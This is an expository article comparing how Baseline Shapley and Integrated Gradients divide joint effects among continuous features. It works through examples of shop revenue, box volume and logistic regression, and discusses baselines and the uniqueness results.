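# How Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide joint effects among continuous features

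## What it means to divide a joint effect between features

Feature attribution explains a single output of a predictive model by giving each input feature a number, called its share, that is meant to measure how much the feature contributed. For example, a bank that has refused a loan because of a model's score might want to know how much of the low score came from the applicant's income and how much from her debts. If the model adds up one term per feature, each feature's share is its term. But in many models, the effect of one feature may depend on another. If the effect of income depends on the debts, part of the score comes from the two together and belongs to neither alone. An attribution method needs a rule for dividing this joint effect, and more than one rule is possible.

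Baseline Shapley splits a joint effect equally among the features involved, while Integrated Gradients splits it according to how steeply the output responds to each feature along the path from a reference input to the input of interest. Attribution methods do disagree in practice. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Such disagreement has several causes, but the treatment of joint effects is the only one left when two methods are otherwise the same.

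Both rules are older than their use in machine learning. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that only one way of dividing what players earn together meets a few conditions of fairness. It is now known as the Shapley value. Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the idea in 1974 to games with a continuum of tiny participants, and economists applied both versions to sharing the cost of a common service among its users. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, used the cost-sharing methods to explain why a known function changed between two points. Two influential papers followed in 2017. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented SHAP, a framework built on the Shapley value, and Kernel SHAP, a procedure for estimating the values from a model's outputs alone. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017),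 in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients, which is the Aumann-Shapley method applied to neural networks. The name Baseline Shapley comes from Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), who in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* criticized the literature for using the name of one supposedly unique value for several different quantities. They also found a counterexample to one of Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients and offer four replacements.

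### The attribution problem

A model f turns n features into one number, such as a house price or the score of a class. Attribution explains the model's prediction for one input, the explained input x, by comparing it with the prediction for a baseline x', whose values stand for "feature absent". For an image, the baseline might be all black. The task is to write the difference f(x) - f(x') as a sum of n shares, one for each feature.

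Sun and Sundararajan illustrate the problem with a firm that buys a good abroad. Its expenditure is the amount times the price times the exchange rate. The firm wants to divide the change since last quarter among the manufacturing department (which determines the amount), the procurement department (which negotiates the price) and the currency market, perhaps to set bonuses. Multiplying each factor's change by the slope of expenditure at the final values can attribute more than the total change. Suppose the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Expenditure rises by 86, but this method attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate, a total of 130.5. Each slope is calculated with the other two factors at their higher final values, so the method counts each joint effect once for every factor involved.

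Investment analysts instead leave the joint effect undivided. To explain why a portfolio did better or worse than a benchmark, they compute one term for the difference in how much money went into each class of assets and another for the difference in returns within each class. They put the product of the two differences, which is the joint effect, into a separate "slack" term. Sun and Sundararajan object that this term makes the sum come out right but gives no insight.

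How to divide a joint effect depends partly on the kind of feature. A yes-or-no feature, such as whether a house has a garage, has only two values. A continuous feature, such as floor area, can take any value between those in the baseline x' and the explained input x, and the model has an output at each one. Shapley's original theory covers only players who are either in the game or out of it. But features in machine learning are mostly continuous, and deep networks often turn even categories into continuous vectors, as Sundararajan and Najmi point out. A method can therefore switch each feature directly from its value in x' to its value in x, as Baseline Shapley does, or move it gradually, as Integrated Gradients does.

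### Main effects and joint effects

For example, an online shop can model its revenue as visits times conversion rate (the fraction of visits that end in a purchase) times average order value. Last month revenue was 100 × 0.02 × 50 = 100, and this month it is 150 × 0.03 × 40 = 180. Revenue rose by 80 although average order value fell, and the owner wants to know how much each factor contributed.

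The natural first step is to change one factor and leave the other two at last month's values. With 150 visits and nothing else changed, revenue would be 150, a gain of 50. The higher conversion rate alone would also add 50, and smaller orders alone would reduce revenue by 20. These are the main effects. Their sum, 80, matches the total change in revenue only because the remaining effects happen to cancel, so the main effects are not a complete explanation.

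To find those effects, consider a hybrid input, one that takes some features from x and the rest from x'. With new visits and new conversion but the old order value, revenue would be 150 × 0.03 × 50 = 225. That is a gain of 125, of which the two main effects explain 100. The other 25 is the joint effect of visits and conversion: the 50 extra visits also convert at the extra 0.01, and each of those sales brings in 50. For two features in general, the joint effect is

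f(x1, x2) - f(x1, x2') - f(x1', x2) + f(x1', x2').

The last term has a plus sign because each of the two subtractions removes the baseline output once. Joint effects of larger groups are also calculated by inclusion and exclusion. Let v(S) be the model's output at the hybrid input that takes the features in the group S from x and all others from x'. The joint effect of S is then the sum of (-1)^(|S| - |T|) × v(T) over every group T inside S, including the empty group and S itself, where |S| is the number of features in S. This is the change in output from the whole group minus the effects of all its smaller groups. The shop's three factors have seven effects, which sum to 80: 50 for visits alone, 50 for conversion alone, -20 for order value alone, 25 for visits with conversion, -10 for visits with order value, -10 for conversion with order value, and -5 for all three.

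Game theorists call these quantities Harsanyi dividends, and mathematicians call them a Möbius transform. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, call them synergies and extend them to functions of continuous features. They prove that, for a fixed baseline, there is exactly one way to split a function into a sum of pieces, one for each group of features, so that each piece depends only on the features in its group and is zero whenever any of them equals its baseline value. For the function a + b x1^2 + c sin x2 + d x1 x2^2 with a baseline of zeros, the pieces are the constant a, the main effects b x1^2 and c sin x2, and the joint effect d x1 x2^2.

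The model and the baseline determine how large the joint effects are, and a different baseline can change them completely. Sarpong and Commey take the product x1 x2 at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the product at 0, so the entire change of 1 is a joint effect. From the baseline (1, 0), the first feature doesn't change, so the same change of 1 is a main effect of the second.

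A model with n features has 2^n - 1 main and joint effects, which an attribution must still reduce to n numbers, one for each feature.

### Baseline Shapley: an average over orders

Baseline Shapley starts at x' and switches the features to their values in x one at a time. Each feature receives credit for the change its switch produces. Since that change depends on which features have already switched, the method averages each feature's credit over all n! orders.

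The shop's three features can switch in six orders. Visits add 50 in the two orders where they switch first, 75 when only conversion has switched before them, 40 when only order value has, and 60 in the two orders where they switch last. The average over the six orders is 335/6, or 55.83. The same calculation gives 55.83 for conversion and -31.67 for order value.

Many orders ask the same question of the model, because the effect of switching a feature depends only on which features went before it and not on their sequence. Collecting the duplicates turns the average into a sum over groups. The share of feature i is the sum, over every group S that does not contain i, of

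[ |S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) - v(S) ].

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Both forms of the definition split each joint effect equally among the features involved, although neither makes this explicit. For example, the joint effect of visits and conversion is 25. In any single order, none of it appears while either factor is still at its old value, and all of it appears when the later of the two switches. Each factor is the later one in half of the orders, so each receives 12.5 on average. In a group of three, each member comes last in a third of the orders, so each receives a third of the joint effect. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, following an observation by the economist John Harsanyi, describe a feature's share as its main effect plus an equal part of every joint effect in which it takes part. For the shop, this gives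 the following division.

| Effect | Size | To visits | To conversion | To order value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits alone | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Conversion alone | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Order value alone | -20 | 0 | 0 | -20 |
| Visits and conversion | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Visits and order value | -10 | -5 | 0 | -5 |
| Conversion and order value | -10 | 0 | -5 | -5 |
| All three | -5 | -1.67 | -1.67 | -1.67 |
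| Total | 80 | 55.83 | 55.83 | -31.67 |

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) presents the classical argument for the equal split, which doesn't rest on the convenience of averaging. The argument starts with a game whose value is 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group make no difference, so they get nothing. The members are interchangeable, so they must get equal amounts, and if the amounts are to add up to 1, each gets 1 divided by the size of the group. Every other game is a weighted sum of such games, so its split is the same weighted sum of their splits. The argument is sound for players who are either present or absent. It is weaker for continuous features, because two features may look interchangeable when one compares only hybrid inputs but behave quite differently in between.

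The exact calculation needs the model's output at all 2^n hybrid inputs, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Kernel SHAP replaces this calculation with a regression. It represents each hybrid input as a row of zeros and ones, with one entry per feature, and fits a weighted linear function of those rows to the model's outputs. A row with k ones has weight (n - 1) / [C(n, k) k (n - k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n features. The all-zeros and all-ones rows would have infinite weight, so the regression must match them exactly. When the regression includes every row, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. For the shop, the six middle rows each have weight 1/3, and the fit again returns 55.83, 55.83 and -31.67. With many features, Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of the rows, so the result is an estimate.

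### Integrated Gradients: slopes along a straight line

Integrated Gradients moves all the features at once. It follows the straight line from x' to x, so that when one feature has covered a third of its distance, every other feature has too. At each point of the line it takes the partial derivative of the output with respect to feature i, which is the slope of the output when only that feature moves. The share is the average slope times the distance that the feature travels:

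(xi - xi') × ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x' + t(x - x')) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

At point t on the shop's line, the conversion rate is 0.02 + 0.01t and the order value is 50 - 10t. Their product is the revenue from one more visit. It rises from 1.00 to 1.20 along the line and averages 1.1167, so the share for the 50 extra visits is 50 times 1.1167, or 55.83. An extra unit of order value adds revenue equal to visits times conversion, which rises from 2 to 4.5 and averages 3.1667. Order value fell by 10, so its share is -31.67. Conversion's share is also 55.83.

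The two methods agree exactly here because revenue is a multilinear function, meaning it is linear in each factor when the others are held fixed.

The shares add up to the total because of the chain rule. As t increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of slope times distance. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives both f(x) - f(x') and the sum of the shares, so the two are equal. The same proof works for any smooth route from x' to x, not only a straight line, though the individual shares generally change with the route. Methods that accumulate slopes in this way are called path methods, and for a differentiable function Baseline Shapley is one of them. Its routes run along the edges of the box that has x' and x at opposite corners, moving one feature all the way before changing the next.

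Sundararajan and Najmi describe a construction that connects the edges with the diagonal. It divides each feature's change from baseline to input into m small steps, treats each step as a separate player, and applies the Shapley value to all of them. With m = 1, this is Baseline Shapley. As m grows, nearly all random orderings of the steps give paths close to the diagonal, and for a smooth function the result approaches Integrated Gradients. Both methods can therefore be derived from the Shapley value, so that derivation is not a reason to prefer either one.

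A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, typically 20 to 300 according to Sarpong and Commey. If the shares add up to a total far from f(x) - f(x'), the user needs more points. Integrated Gradients also needs a model with usable slopes, which rules out ensembles of decision trees, whereas Baseline Shapley needs only the model's outputs.

### Three rules that both methods obey

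Completeness is the requirement that the shares add up to f(x) - f(x'). Each share is therefore in the same unit as the output of f, so a share of 55.83 means 55.83 of revenue.

Linearity requires that when a model is a weighted sum of smaller models, each feature's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in the smaller models. If a forecast averages two models, for example, each feature's share should be the average of its shares in the two.

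The unused-feature rule, which the literature calls "dummy" or "null feature", requires a share of zero for any feature the model doesn't use. Some versions of the Shapley value break this rule.

Sun and Sundararajan show that when a model is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, the rules require each feature to get exactly the change in its own term. Any model can be split into main effects and joint effects, and by linearity a feature's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of these pieces. Each main effect must go entirely to its own feature, so two methods that follow the rules and use the same baseline can differ only in how they divide the joint effects. For that division, the rules require only that features not involved in a joint effect get no share of it. Sundararajan and Najmi note that even if features with symmetric roles and equal values must also get equal shares,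 infinitely many methods remain for continuous features, and singling out one of them takes extra axioms.

### What "absent" can mean

Last month is an obvious baseline for the shop because it really happened, but most models have no obvious baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Distill, 2020) discusses a medical model that has blood sugar as a feature. Practitioners commonly set every feature to zero in the baseline, but a blood sugar level of zero is fatal, so it is not a neutral way to represent "unknown". If a patient's level really were zero, Integrated Gradients would attribute none of the predicted danger to it, because it would be the same as the baseline. Similarly, when the baseline is a black image, Integrated Gradients attributes nothing to black pixels, even if they are important.

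The freedom to choose a baseline can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a rejected loan applicant with a baseline of her own age. Age then gets a share of zero, and the explanation focuses on things she can change.

If no single baseline stands out, one can draw many from the data, compute the shares against each and average them. What counts as absence then doesn't depend on one arbitrary input, and averaging preserves linearity and the unused-feature rule. But the user still has to choose the distribution the baselines come from. Suppose two yes-or-no features are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 otherwise, and the model multiplies them. For the input (1, 1), baselines taken from real cases give each feature an average share of 0.25. If one draws the two baseline values independently, each feature is still 1 half the time, but the baselines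 now include (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data, and the average share rises to 0.375.

A third approach conditions on the data, so v(S) is the model's average output over the cases that agree with the explained input on the features in S. This avoids impossible combinations but breaks the unused-feature rule. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two features, x and y, and a model that computes y squared and ignores x. Nearly all the data consist of the cases (1, 1) and (1, 2) in equal numbers, with an average output of 2.5. The input to explain is a very rare case, (5, 5), with an output of 25. Only this case has x = 5, so fixing x first raises the average output from 2.5 to 25, and then fixing y adds nothing. If y is fixed first, y gets the whole increase. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 11.25, so x gets credit even though the model ignores it.

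The problem is worse for continuous features, because exact values seldom repeat. If each value in the explained input occurs only once in the data, any single feature identifies the case, and all features get equal shares whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi saw both problems on data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of ten features, but the conditional method gave non-zero shares to the other seven. A tiny amount of noise in the data would have made all ten shares identical. Treating nearby values as equal reduces the problem, but someone must choose how close the values have to be.

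The conditional approach still has defenders. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland favoured it for risk management, because the alternative evaluates the model on combinations that the data never contain, and that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum rejected it for confusing association with causation. The two groups are partly answering different questions. Conditional shares measure how much a feature helps an observer predict the model's output, which can be a good deal even if the model ignores the feature. They are therefore unsuitable for an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses a forbidden characteristic, since a characteristic the model never uses can still receive a share.

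## A product in which one feature is squared

In the shop example, revenue was a plain product of three factors, and Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients agreed exactly. Squaring one factor is enough to make them disagree. The volume of a box with a square base is f = x1^2 x2, where x1 is the side of the base and x2 is the height. The explained input is a box with a side of 3 and a height of 2, and the baseline is (0, 0). Each method divides the box's volume of 18 between the side and the height.

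Neither feature has a main effect, because the volume is zero when either the base or the height is zero. The entire 18 is a joint effect, so each feature's share depends only on how a method divides joint effects.

Baseline Shapley averages over the two orders in which the side and height can switch. In either order, the volume stays at 0 until the second feature switches and adds 18, so each feature gets 9 on average.

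Integrated Gradients enlarges the box gradually, so at point t the side is 3t and the height is 2t. The slope with respect to the side is 2 x1 x2, or 12t^2, which averages 4 along the line. The side grows by 3, so its share is 12. The slope with respect to the height is x1^2, or 9t^2, which averages 3. The height grows by 2, so its share is 6.

### Equal parts or exponents

Baseline Shapley splits every joint effect equally and evaluates the function only with each feature at its baseline or input value. It would therefore assign 9 to each feature for any function that is 0 when either feature is at its baseline and 18 when both are at their input values.

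For Integrated Gradients, take any monomial x1^m1 × ... × xn^mn with a baseline of zeros, and let M be the sum of the exponents. The partial derivative with respect to xi is mi times the monomial divided by xi. It has one factor fewer than the monomial, so at point t it equals t^(M-1) times its value at the end of the line. Multiplying by the distance xi cancels the division by xi, which leaves mi × f(x) × t^(M-1). The integral of t^(M-1) from 0 to 1 is 1/M, so the share of feature i is

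[ mi / (m1 + ... + mn) ] × f(x).

The side has exponent 2 and the height has exponent 1, hence two thirds and one third of 18.

The sizes of the features don't affect these fractions. In a box with a side of 1 and a height of 100, the side still gets two thirds of the volume. The exponents measure how strongly the output responds to a proportional change in each feature. Increasing the side by 1 percent adds about 2 percent to the volume, while increasing the height by 1 percent adds 1 percent. The exponents also depend on which quantity is used as the feature. If the model used the area of the base instead of its side, the volume would be a plain product, and both methods would give 9 to each feature.

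A model that records the width and depth of the base separately also illustrates the exponent rule. The volume is then a product of three lengths, and both methods give 6 to each. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the base 12 whether the model describes it with one feature or two. Baseline Shapley gives it 12 with two features but 9 with one.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a more extreme case, x1^100 x2, with both features 2 above their baseline values, so the output is 2^101. Baseline Shapley gives each feature half, which they find unsophisticated and intuitively wrong for a function whose mechanism we know. Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 to the first feature and 1/101 to the second, which they consider much more equitable.

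The example is less decisive than it looks. It is persuasive partly because the first factor, 2^100, is so much larger than the second, 2, but the Integrated Gradients split depends only on the exponents. If x1 were 1 and x2 were 2^101, the output would be the same and its magnitude would come entirely from the second factor, yet Integrated Gradients would still give 100/101 to the first feature. There is also a case for the equal split here, since returning either feature to its baseline removes the entire output.

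### Gradient times input counts too much

Gradient times input, a method that requires less computation, multiplies each feature's value by the slope at the explained input only. For the box, the slope with respect to the side is 12 at that input, so the side gets 12 × 3 = 36. The height gets 9 × 2 = 18. The total is 54, three times the actual volume.

Gradient times input gives too large a total because the volume grows slowly at first and quickly at the end. Along the line, the volume equals 18t^3, which increases at an average rate of 18 but a final rate of 54. Gradient times input applies the final rate to the whole line. For any monomial with a zero baseline, it gives feature i a share of mi × f(x), without dividing by M, so the total is M times too large. For x1^100 x2, the total is 101 times the output. The importing firm in Sun and Sundararajan's example had the same problem, which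 is small only when the changes are slight.

A method can also overcount without using slopes. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, discuss Occlusion-1, which measures how much the output drops when one feature returns to its baseline. For the box, removing either feature lowers the output by the full 18, so the two attributions total 36. Occlusion-1 counts a joint effect once for each feature involved, whereas gradient times input counts a monomial as many times as the sum of its exponents. Their example is a score for recognizing a study room, 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 otherwise. With all three present, the score is 5. The Shapley value gives the book its main effect of 3 plus a third of the joint effect, or 3.67. Occlusion-1 gives the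 book the full 5 and the desk and the lamp 2 each, for a total of 9.

Deng and colleagues show that fourteen attribution methods can be written as weighted sums of main and joint effects. They propose three conditions for the weights, which match what completeness, linearity and the unused-feature rule already require. The conditions exclude the overcounting methods. Both the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients satisfy all three, so the conditions give no reason to prefer a split of 12 and 6 to one of 9 and 9.

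For a single monomial, gradient times input at least preserves the ratio between the features, since 36 to 18 is the same as 12 to 6. For a sum of monomials, it also distorts the ratio, because it inflates each term by a different factor. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) compare methods on x1 + x1 x2^2, where the second feature is squared. At (3, 2), with a baseline of zeros, the first term is 3 and the second is 12.

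| Method | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 3 + 6 = 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 + 4 = 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Gradient times input | 3 + 12 = 15 | 24 | 39 |

The two complete methods disagree about which feature matters more. A user who wanted only a ranking would still have to choose between them.

Baniecki and colleagues use the example to measure how much the presence of one feature changes the share of another. If x2 returns to 0, the Integrated Gradients share of x1 falls by 4, from 7 to 3. If x1 returns to 0, the share of x2 falls by 8, from 8 to 0. So x1 affects the share of x2 twice as much as x2 affects the share of x1, while under Baseline Shapley both effects are 6. They apply the same kind of comparison to words in language models and to models that match images with text.

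How badly gradient times input fails depends on how curved the model is. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for a smooth model, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and a sensitivity condition equals gradient times input plus a remainder. The model's second derivatives bound the remainder, which is zero for a linear model. The box is far from linear, so its remainders are large, at -24 and -12 for Integrated Gradients and -27 and -9 for Baseline Shapley.

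### Why the exponents appear

The exponent rule follows from applying the equal split to small pieces of each feature's change. Sundararajan and Najmi do this by moving each feature in m equal steps and counting every step as a separate player. For the box with m = 2, the side grows in two steps of 1.5 and the height in two steps of 1. The side's steps can take any two of the four places in the sequence, which gives six patterns. The side's credit is 0 if both of its steps come first, 18 if both come last, and 6.75, 9, 13.5 and 15.75 in the four mixed patterns. The average is 10.5, compared with 9 when each feature moves in a single step.

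For larger m, imagine the finished box as m × m × m small blocks, each with a position in the width, depth and height. Because the base is square, each step of the side extends both the width and the depth. A block therefore appears once the steps of the side for its width and depth positions and the step of the height for its level have all arrived.

For most blocks the two positions in the base differ, so the block needs two different steps of the side and one step of the height. That makes three players, two of which belong to the side, and an equal split gives the side two thirds of the block. The exceptions are the blocks on the diagonal of the base, where the position in the width and the position in the depth are the same. These need only one step of the side and one of the height, so the side gets half. They make up 1/m of all the blocks, and the side's total share is

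18 × [ 2/3 × (1 - 1/m) + 1/2 × 1/m ] = 12 - 3/m.

With one step (m = 1), every block is on the diagonal and the share is 9. The share is 11.7 with 10 steps and 11.97 with 100, and it approaches 12, the Integrated Gradients share, as the number of steps grows. A typical small piece of the output requires a number of steps from each feature equal to that feature's exponent.

The same construction explains why Integrated Gradients needs only the straight line. If the side and the height each have 100 steps and all 200 arrive in random order, the side has usually completed between 43 and 57 of its steps after the first 100 arrivals. With 10,000 steps each, it has usually completed between 49.3 and 50.7 percent of its steps at the halfway point, so the two features advance almost together. Giving the side twice as many steps as the height would not change this, as long as each feature's steps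 are equal in size on the scale that the model uses.

In their paper on characterizing Integrated Gradients, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that single-route methods also require the least computation of any path method. They prove that, among single-route methods in which no feature reverses direction along the route, Integrated Gradients is the only one that preserves symmetry between features and doesn't depend on a feature's unit or zero point.

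Researchers still use the limit of many small players. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) explains neural operators, which are networks that take an entire function as input, such as the speed of a fluid at every point of a region. A computer has to sample that function on a grid, and if each grid point is a player, halving the spacing doubles the number of players on a line. Stiller and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the Aumann-Shapley value, which doesn't depend on the grid. For a simple equation of fluid flow, they compare its predictions with ordinary Shapley values, rescaled for the number of players, on grids of 32 and 128 points. The two are closer on the finer grid. Both the predictions and the Shapley values are estimates, so the comparison illustrates the limit but doesn't test it exactly.

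Whether small steps are the right players depends on the feature. A shop's visits arrive a few at a time, and one can imagine a box growing gradually. If the only options are the whole change or no change, the steps are a mathematical device and the argument for the exponent rule is weaker.

### Moving the baseline

Suppose the baseline is a box of side 1 and height 1 instead of nothing. The volume rises from 1 to 18, a change of 17. Lengthening only the side gives a volume of 9, so the side's main effect is 8. Raising only the height gives a volume of 2, so the height's main effect is 1. The joint effect is the remaining 8. Baseline Shapley splits it equally, for total shares of 12 for the side and 5 for the height.

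It would be a mistake to apply the exponents 2 and 1 to this joint effect. The exponent rule holds for powers of the distance from the baseline, and these are the same as powers of the features only when the baseline is zero. So let u = x1 - 1 and v = x2 - 1, and rewrite the function as

(1 + u)^2 (1 + v) = 1 + 2u + u^2 + v + 2uv + u^2 v.

This is the function's Taylor expansion around the baseline. Deng and colleagues show that the terms containing all of a group's features and no others add up to that group's joint effect. At the explained input, u is 2 and v is 1, so 2uv and u^2 v are each 4 and the joint effect is 8. Integrated Gradients splits 2uv equally because u and v have the same exponent, but it gives two thirds of u^2 v to the side because u has exponent 2 and v has exponent 1.

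| Term | Value | Baseline Shapley: side | Baseline Shapley: height | Integrated Gradients: side | Integrated Gradients: height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2u | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| u^2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| v | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2uv | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| u^2 v | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Total | 17 | 12 | 5 | 12.67 | 4.33 |

Integrated Gradients thus divides the joint effect into 4.67 and 3.33.

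Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, derive formulas for both methods with any baseline. For the box, the height's share is

- Baseline Shapley: (x2 - x2') × (x1^2 + x1'^2) / 2
- Integrated Gradients: (x2 - x2') × (x1^2 + x1 x1' + x1'^2) / 3

Each formula multiplies the change in height by an average area of the base. Baseline Shapley averages only the first and last areas, 1 and 9, and gets 5. Integrated Gradients averages the area over every side length from 1 to 3 and gets 4.33. The second average is lower because the area grows faster as the side gets longer, so the area is below 5 for more than half of that range.

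The two methods differ less when the baseline is closer to the input, because a square is nearly linear over a short distance, which makes the function nearly multilinear. Integrated Gradients gives the side 67 percent of the joint effect from a baseline of (0, 0), 58 percent from (1, 1) and 53 percent from (2, 1).

With other baselines, the disagreement can be far larger than the joint effect. One example is the baseline (-3, 0), which the function accepts even though a box can't have negative values. Since (-3)^2 and 3^2 are both 9, switching x1 never changes the output, whatever the value of x2. The joint effect is therefore zero, and Baseline Shapley gives 0 to x1 and the entire 18 to x2.

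Integrated Gradients gives 12 to x1 and 6 to x2. In the expansion around (-3, 0), the joint effect consists of two terms, -72 and 72, which cancel in the total but are divided differently. The -72 term has equal exponents, so each feature receives -36. In the 72 term, the change in x1 is squared, so x1 receives 48 and x2 receives 24. Together, these shares move 12 from x2 to x1, even though the total joint effect is zero. Both methods' answers are defensible. Shapley values reflect that replacing -3 with 3 has no effect on the output, while Integrated Gradients reflects that the output changes as x1 moves gradually from -3 to 3.

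### What the uniqueness results establish

Both rules assume that the joint effects themselves are settled. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, in their paper on synergies, prove that four axioms allow only one complete account of them:

- The effects of all groups add up to f(x) - f(x').
- A group that contains an unused feature has no effect.
- If a group has no effect in some function, adding that function to the model leaves the group's effect in the model unchanged.
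- If the output stays constant while the features in a group vary and all others remain at the baseline, the group has no effect.

The proof starts with single features and builds up to larger groups. To find a group's effect, we hold every other feature at its baseline. This doesn't change the group's effect, by the last two axioms, and only the group and its subgroups can have any effect in the resulting function, by the second. If the effects of all the smaller groups are already known, the requirement that the effects add up leaves only one possible value for the group's effect, which is the joint effect given by inclusion and exclusion.

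The Shapley value is the only linear method that splits every joint effect equally among the features involved, a result they credit to Michel Grabisch (1997). For gradient methods, they replace whole joint effects with monomials and add a continuity condition. As more terms of a model's Taylor expansion around the baseline are included, the shares for these approximations must approach the shares for the model. If a linear method meets this condition, the way it divides monomials determines its shares for every analytic function. Integrated Gradients is the only such method that divides each monomial among its features in proportion to their exponents.

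A function is analytic if a power series reproduces it around every point. Networks built from smooth components such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, are analytic. Networks that contain a maximum or a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, are not, because these functions have kinks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn reply that an analytic function can approximate a kink as closely as desired, and Deng and colleagues likewise replace the ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it.

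The theorem also has an unstated condition that the Taylor series must converge all the way from the baseline to the input. Not every analytic function meets this condition. For example, the sigmoid's series around 0 diverges for inputs beyond π (about 3.14), even though the function is smooth there. The result therefore holds for polynomials such as the volume of the box, but for many networks it holds only when the input is close enough to the baseline.

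Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't determine how to divide a monomial. When the series converges, Baseline Shapley also satisfies linearity and continuity, but it divides each monomial equally among its features instead of in proportion to their exponents. A method that divided monomials in proportion to the squares of the exponents would satisfy them too, and would give the side of the box 14.4 and the height 3.6. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider gradient methods more sophisticated for continuous features because they can distinguish between the members of a group. But they think there probably isn't a single best method, and they recommend choosing one according to the application.

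## A weighted sum passed through a curve or a cut-off

Many models multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and pass the sum through a single function h. In logistic regression, h is an S-shaped curve that turns the sum into a probability. In many neural networks, h is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The sum itself has no joint effects, so any joint effects in the model come from the shape of h.

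Let a feature's contribution ci be its weight times its change from baseline to input, and let C be the total of all the contributions. Along the straight line from x' to x, the sum moves at a constant rate from its baseline value s' to s' + C. The slope of the output with respect to a feature is the feature's weight times the slope of h at the current sum. Integrated Gradients therefore gives feature i a share of ci times the average slope of h between s' and s' + C. That average is the total change in h divided by C, so the share is

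(ci / C) × [f(x) - f(x')].

Integrated Gradients divides the change in output among the features in the same proportions whatever the curve, which affects only the size of the change. Baseline Shapley's proportions can vary with the curve, because each feature's share depends on where on the curve that feature is switched from its baseline value to its actual value.

### A logistic regression

Suppose a bank uses logistic regression to predict loan repayment. The weighted sum is the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default. The curve h(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(-s)) converts log-odds into a probability of repayment. The baseline applicant has log-odds of -2, or a probability of 0.119. The applicant whose prediction we want to explain has log-odds of 2, or a probability of 0.881. Her income contributes 1 to the difference of 4 in log-odds,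 and her credit history contributes 3.

Integrated Gradients gives a quarter of the 0.762 increase (0.190) to income and three quarters (0.571) to credit history. For Baseline Shapley, we need the change in output from each switch in each order.

| Switch | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, first | -2 | -1 | 0.150 |
| Income, second | 1 | 2 | 0.150 |
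| Credit history, first | -2 | 1 | 0.612 |
| Credit history, second | -1 | 2 | 0.612 |

The Shapley shares are 0.150 for income and 0.612 for credit history. Income gets less than under Integrated Gradients because it switches near a flat end of the curve in both orders. Credit history crosses the steep middle in both orders, so it gets 0.204 per unit of log-odds, compared with 0.150 for income. Integrated Gradients moves both features through the middle together and gives each 0.190 per unit.

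Gradient times input keeps the ratio of 1 to 3 but gets the total wrong, as it did for the box, this time by making it too low. The curve has flattened to a slope of 0.105 by the time the log-odds reach 2, so the method gives 0.105 and 0.315 and leaves almost half of the increase unexplained. Sundararajan and colleagues give an extreme case with one feature, 1 - max(0, 1 - x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At the input x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives the only feature no credit.

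### A disagreement without a joint effect

In the bank's example, each feature adds the same amount whether it switches first or second. The joint effect is therefore zero, and Baseline Shapley gives each feature its main effect. Integrated Gradients, however, gives income 0.041 more than its main effect and credit history 0.041 less.

The joint effect is zero at the end of the line, but not on the way there. Synergy, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define it, has a value at every point along the line. Two thirds of the way along, income has contributed 0.667 to the log-odds and credit history 2, and their joint effect is 0.071. It then falls back to zero because the curve flattens.

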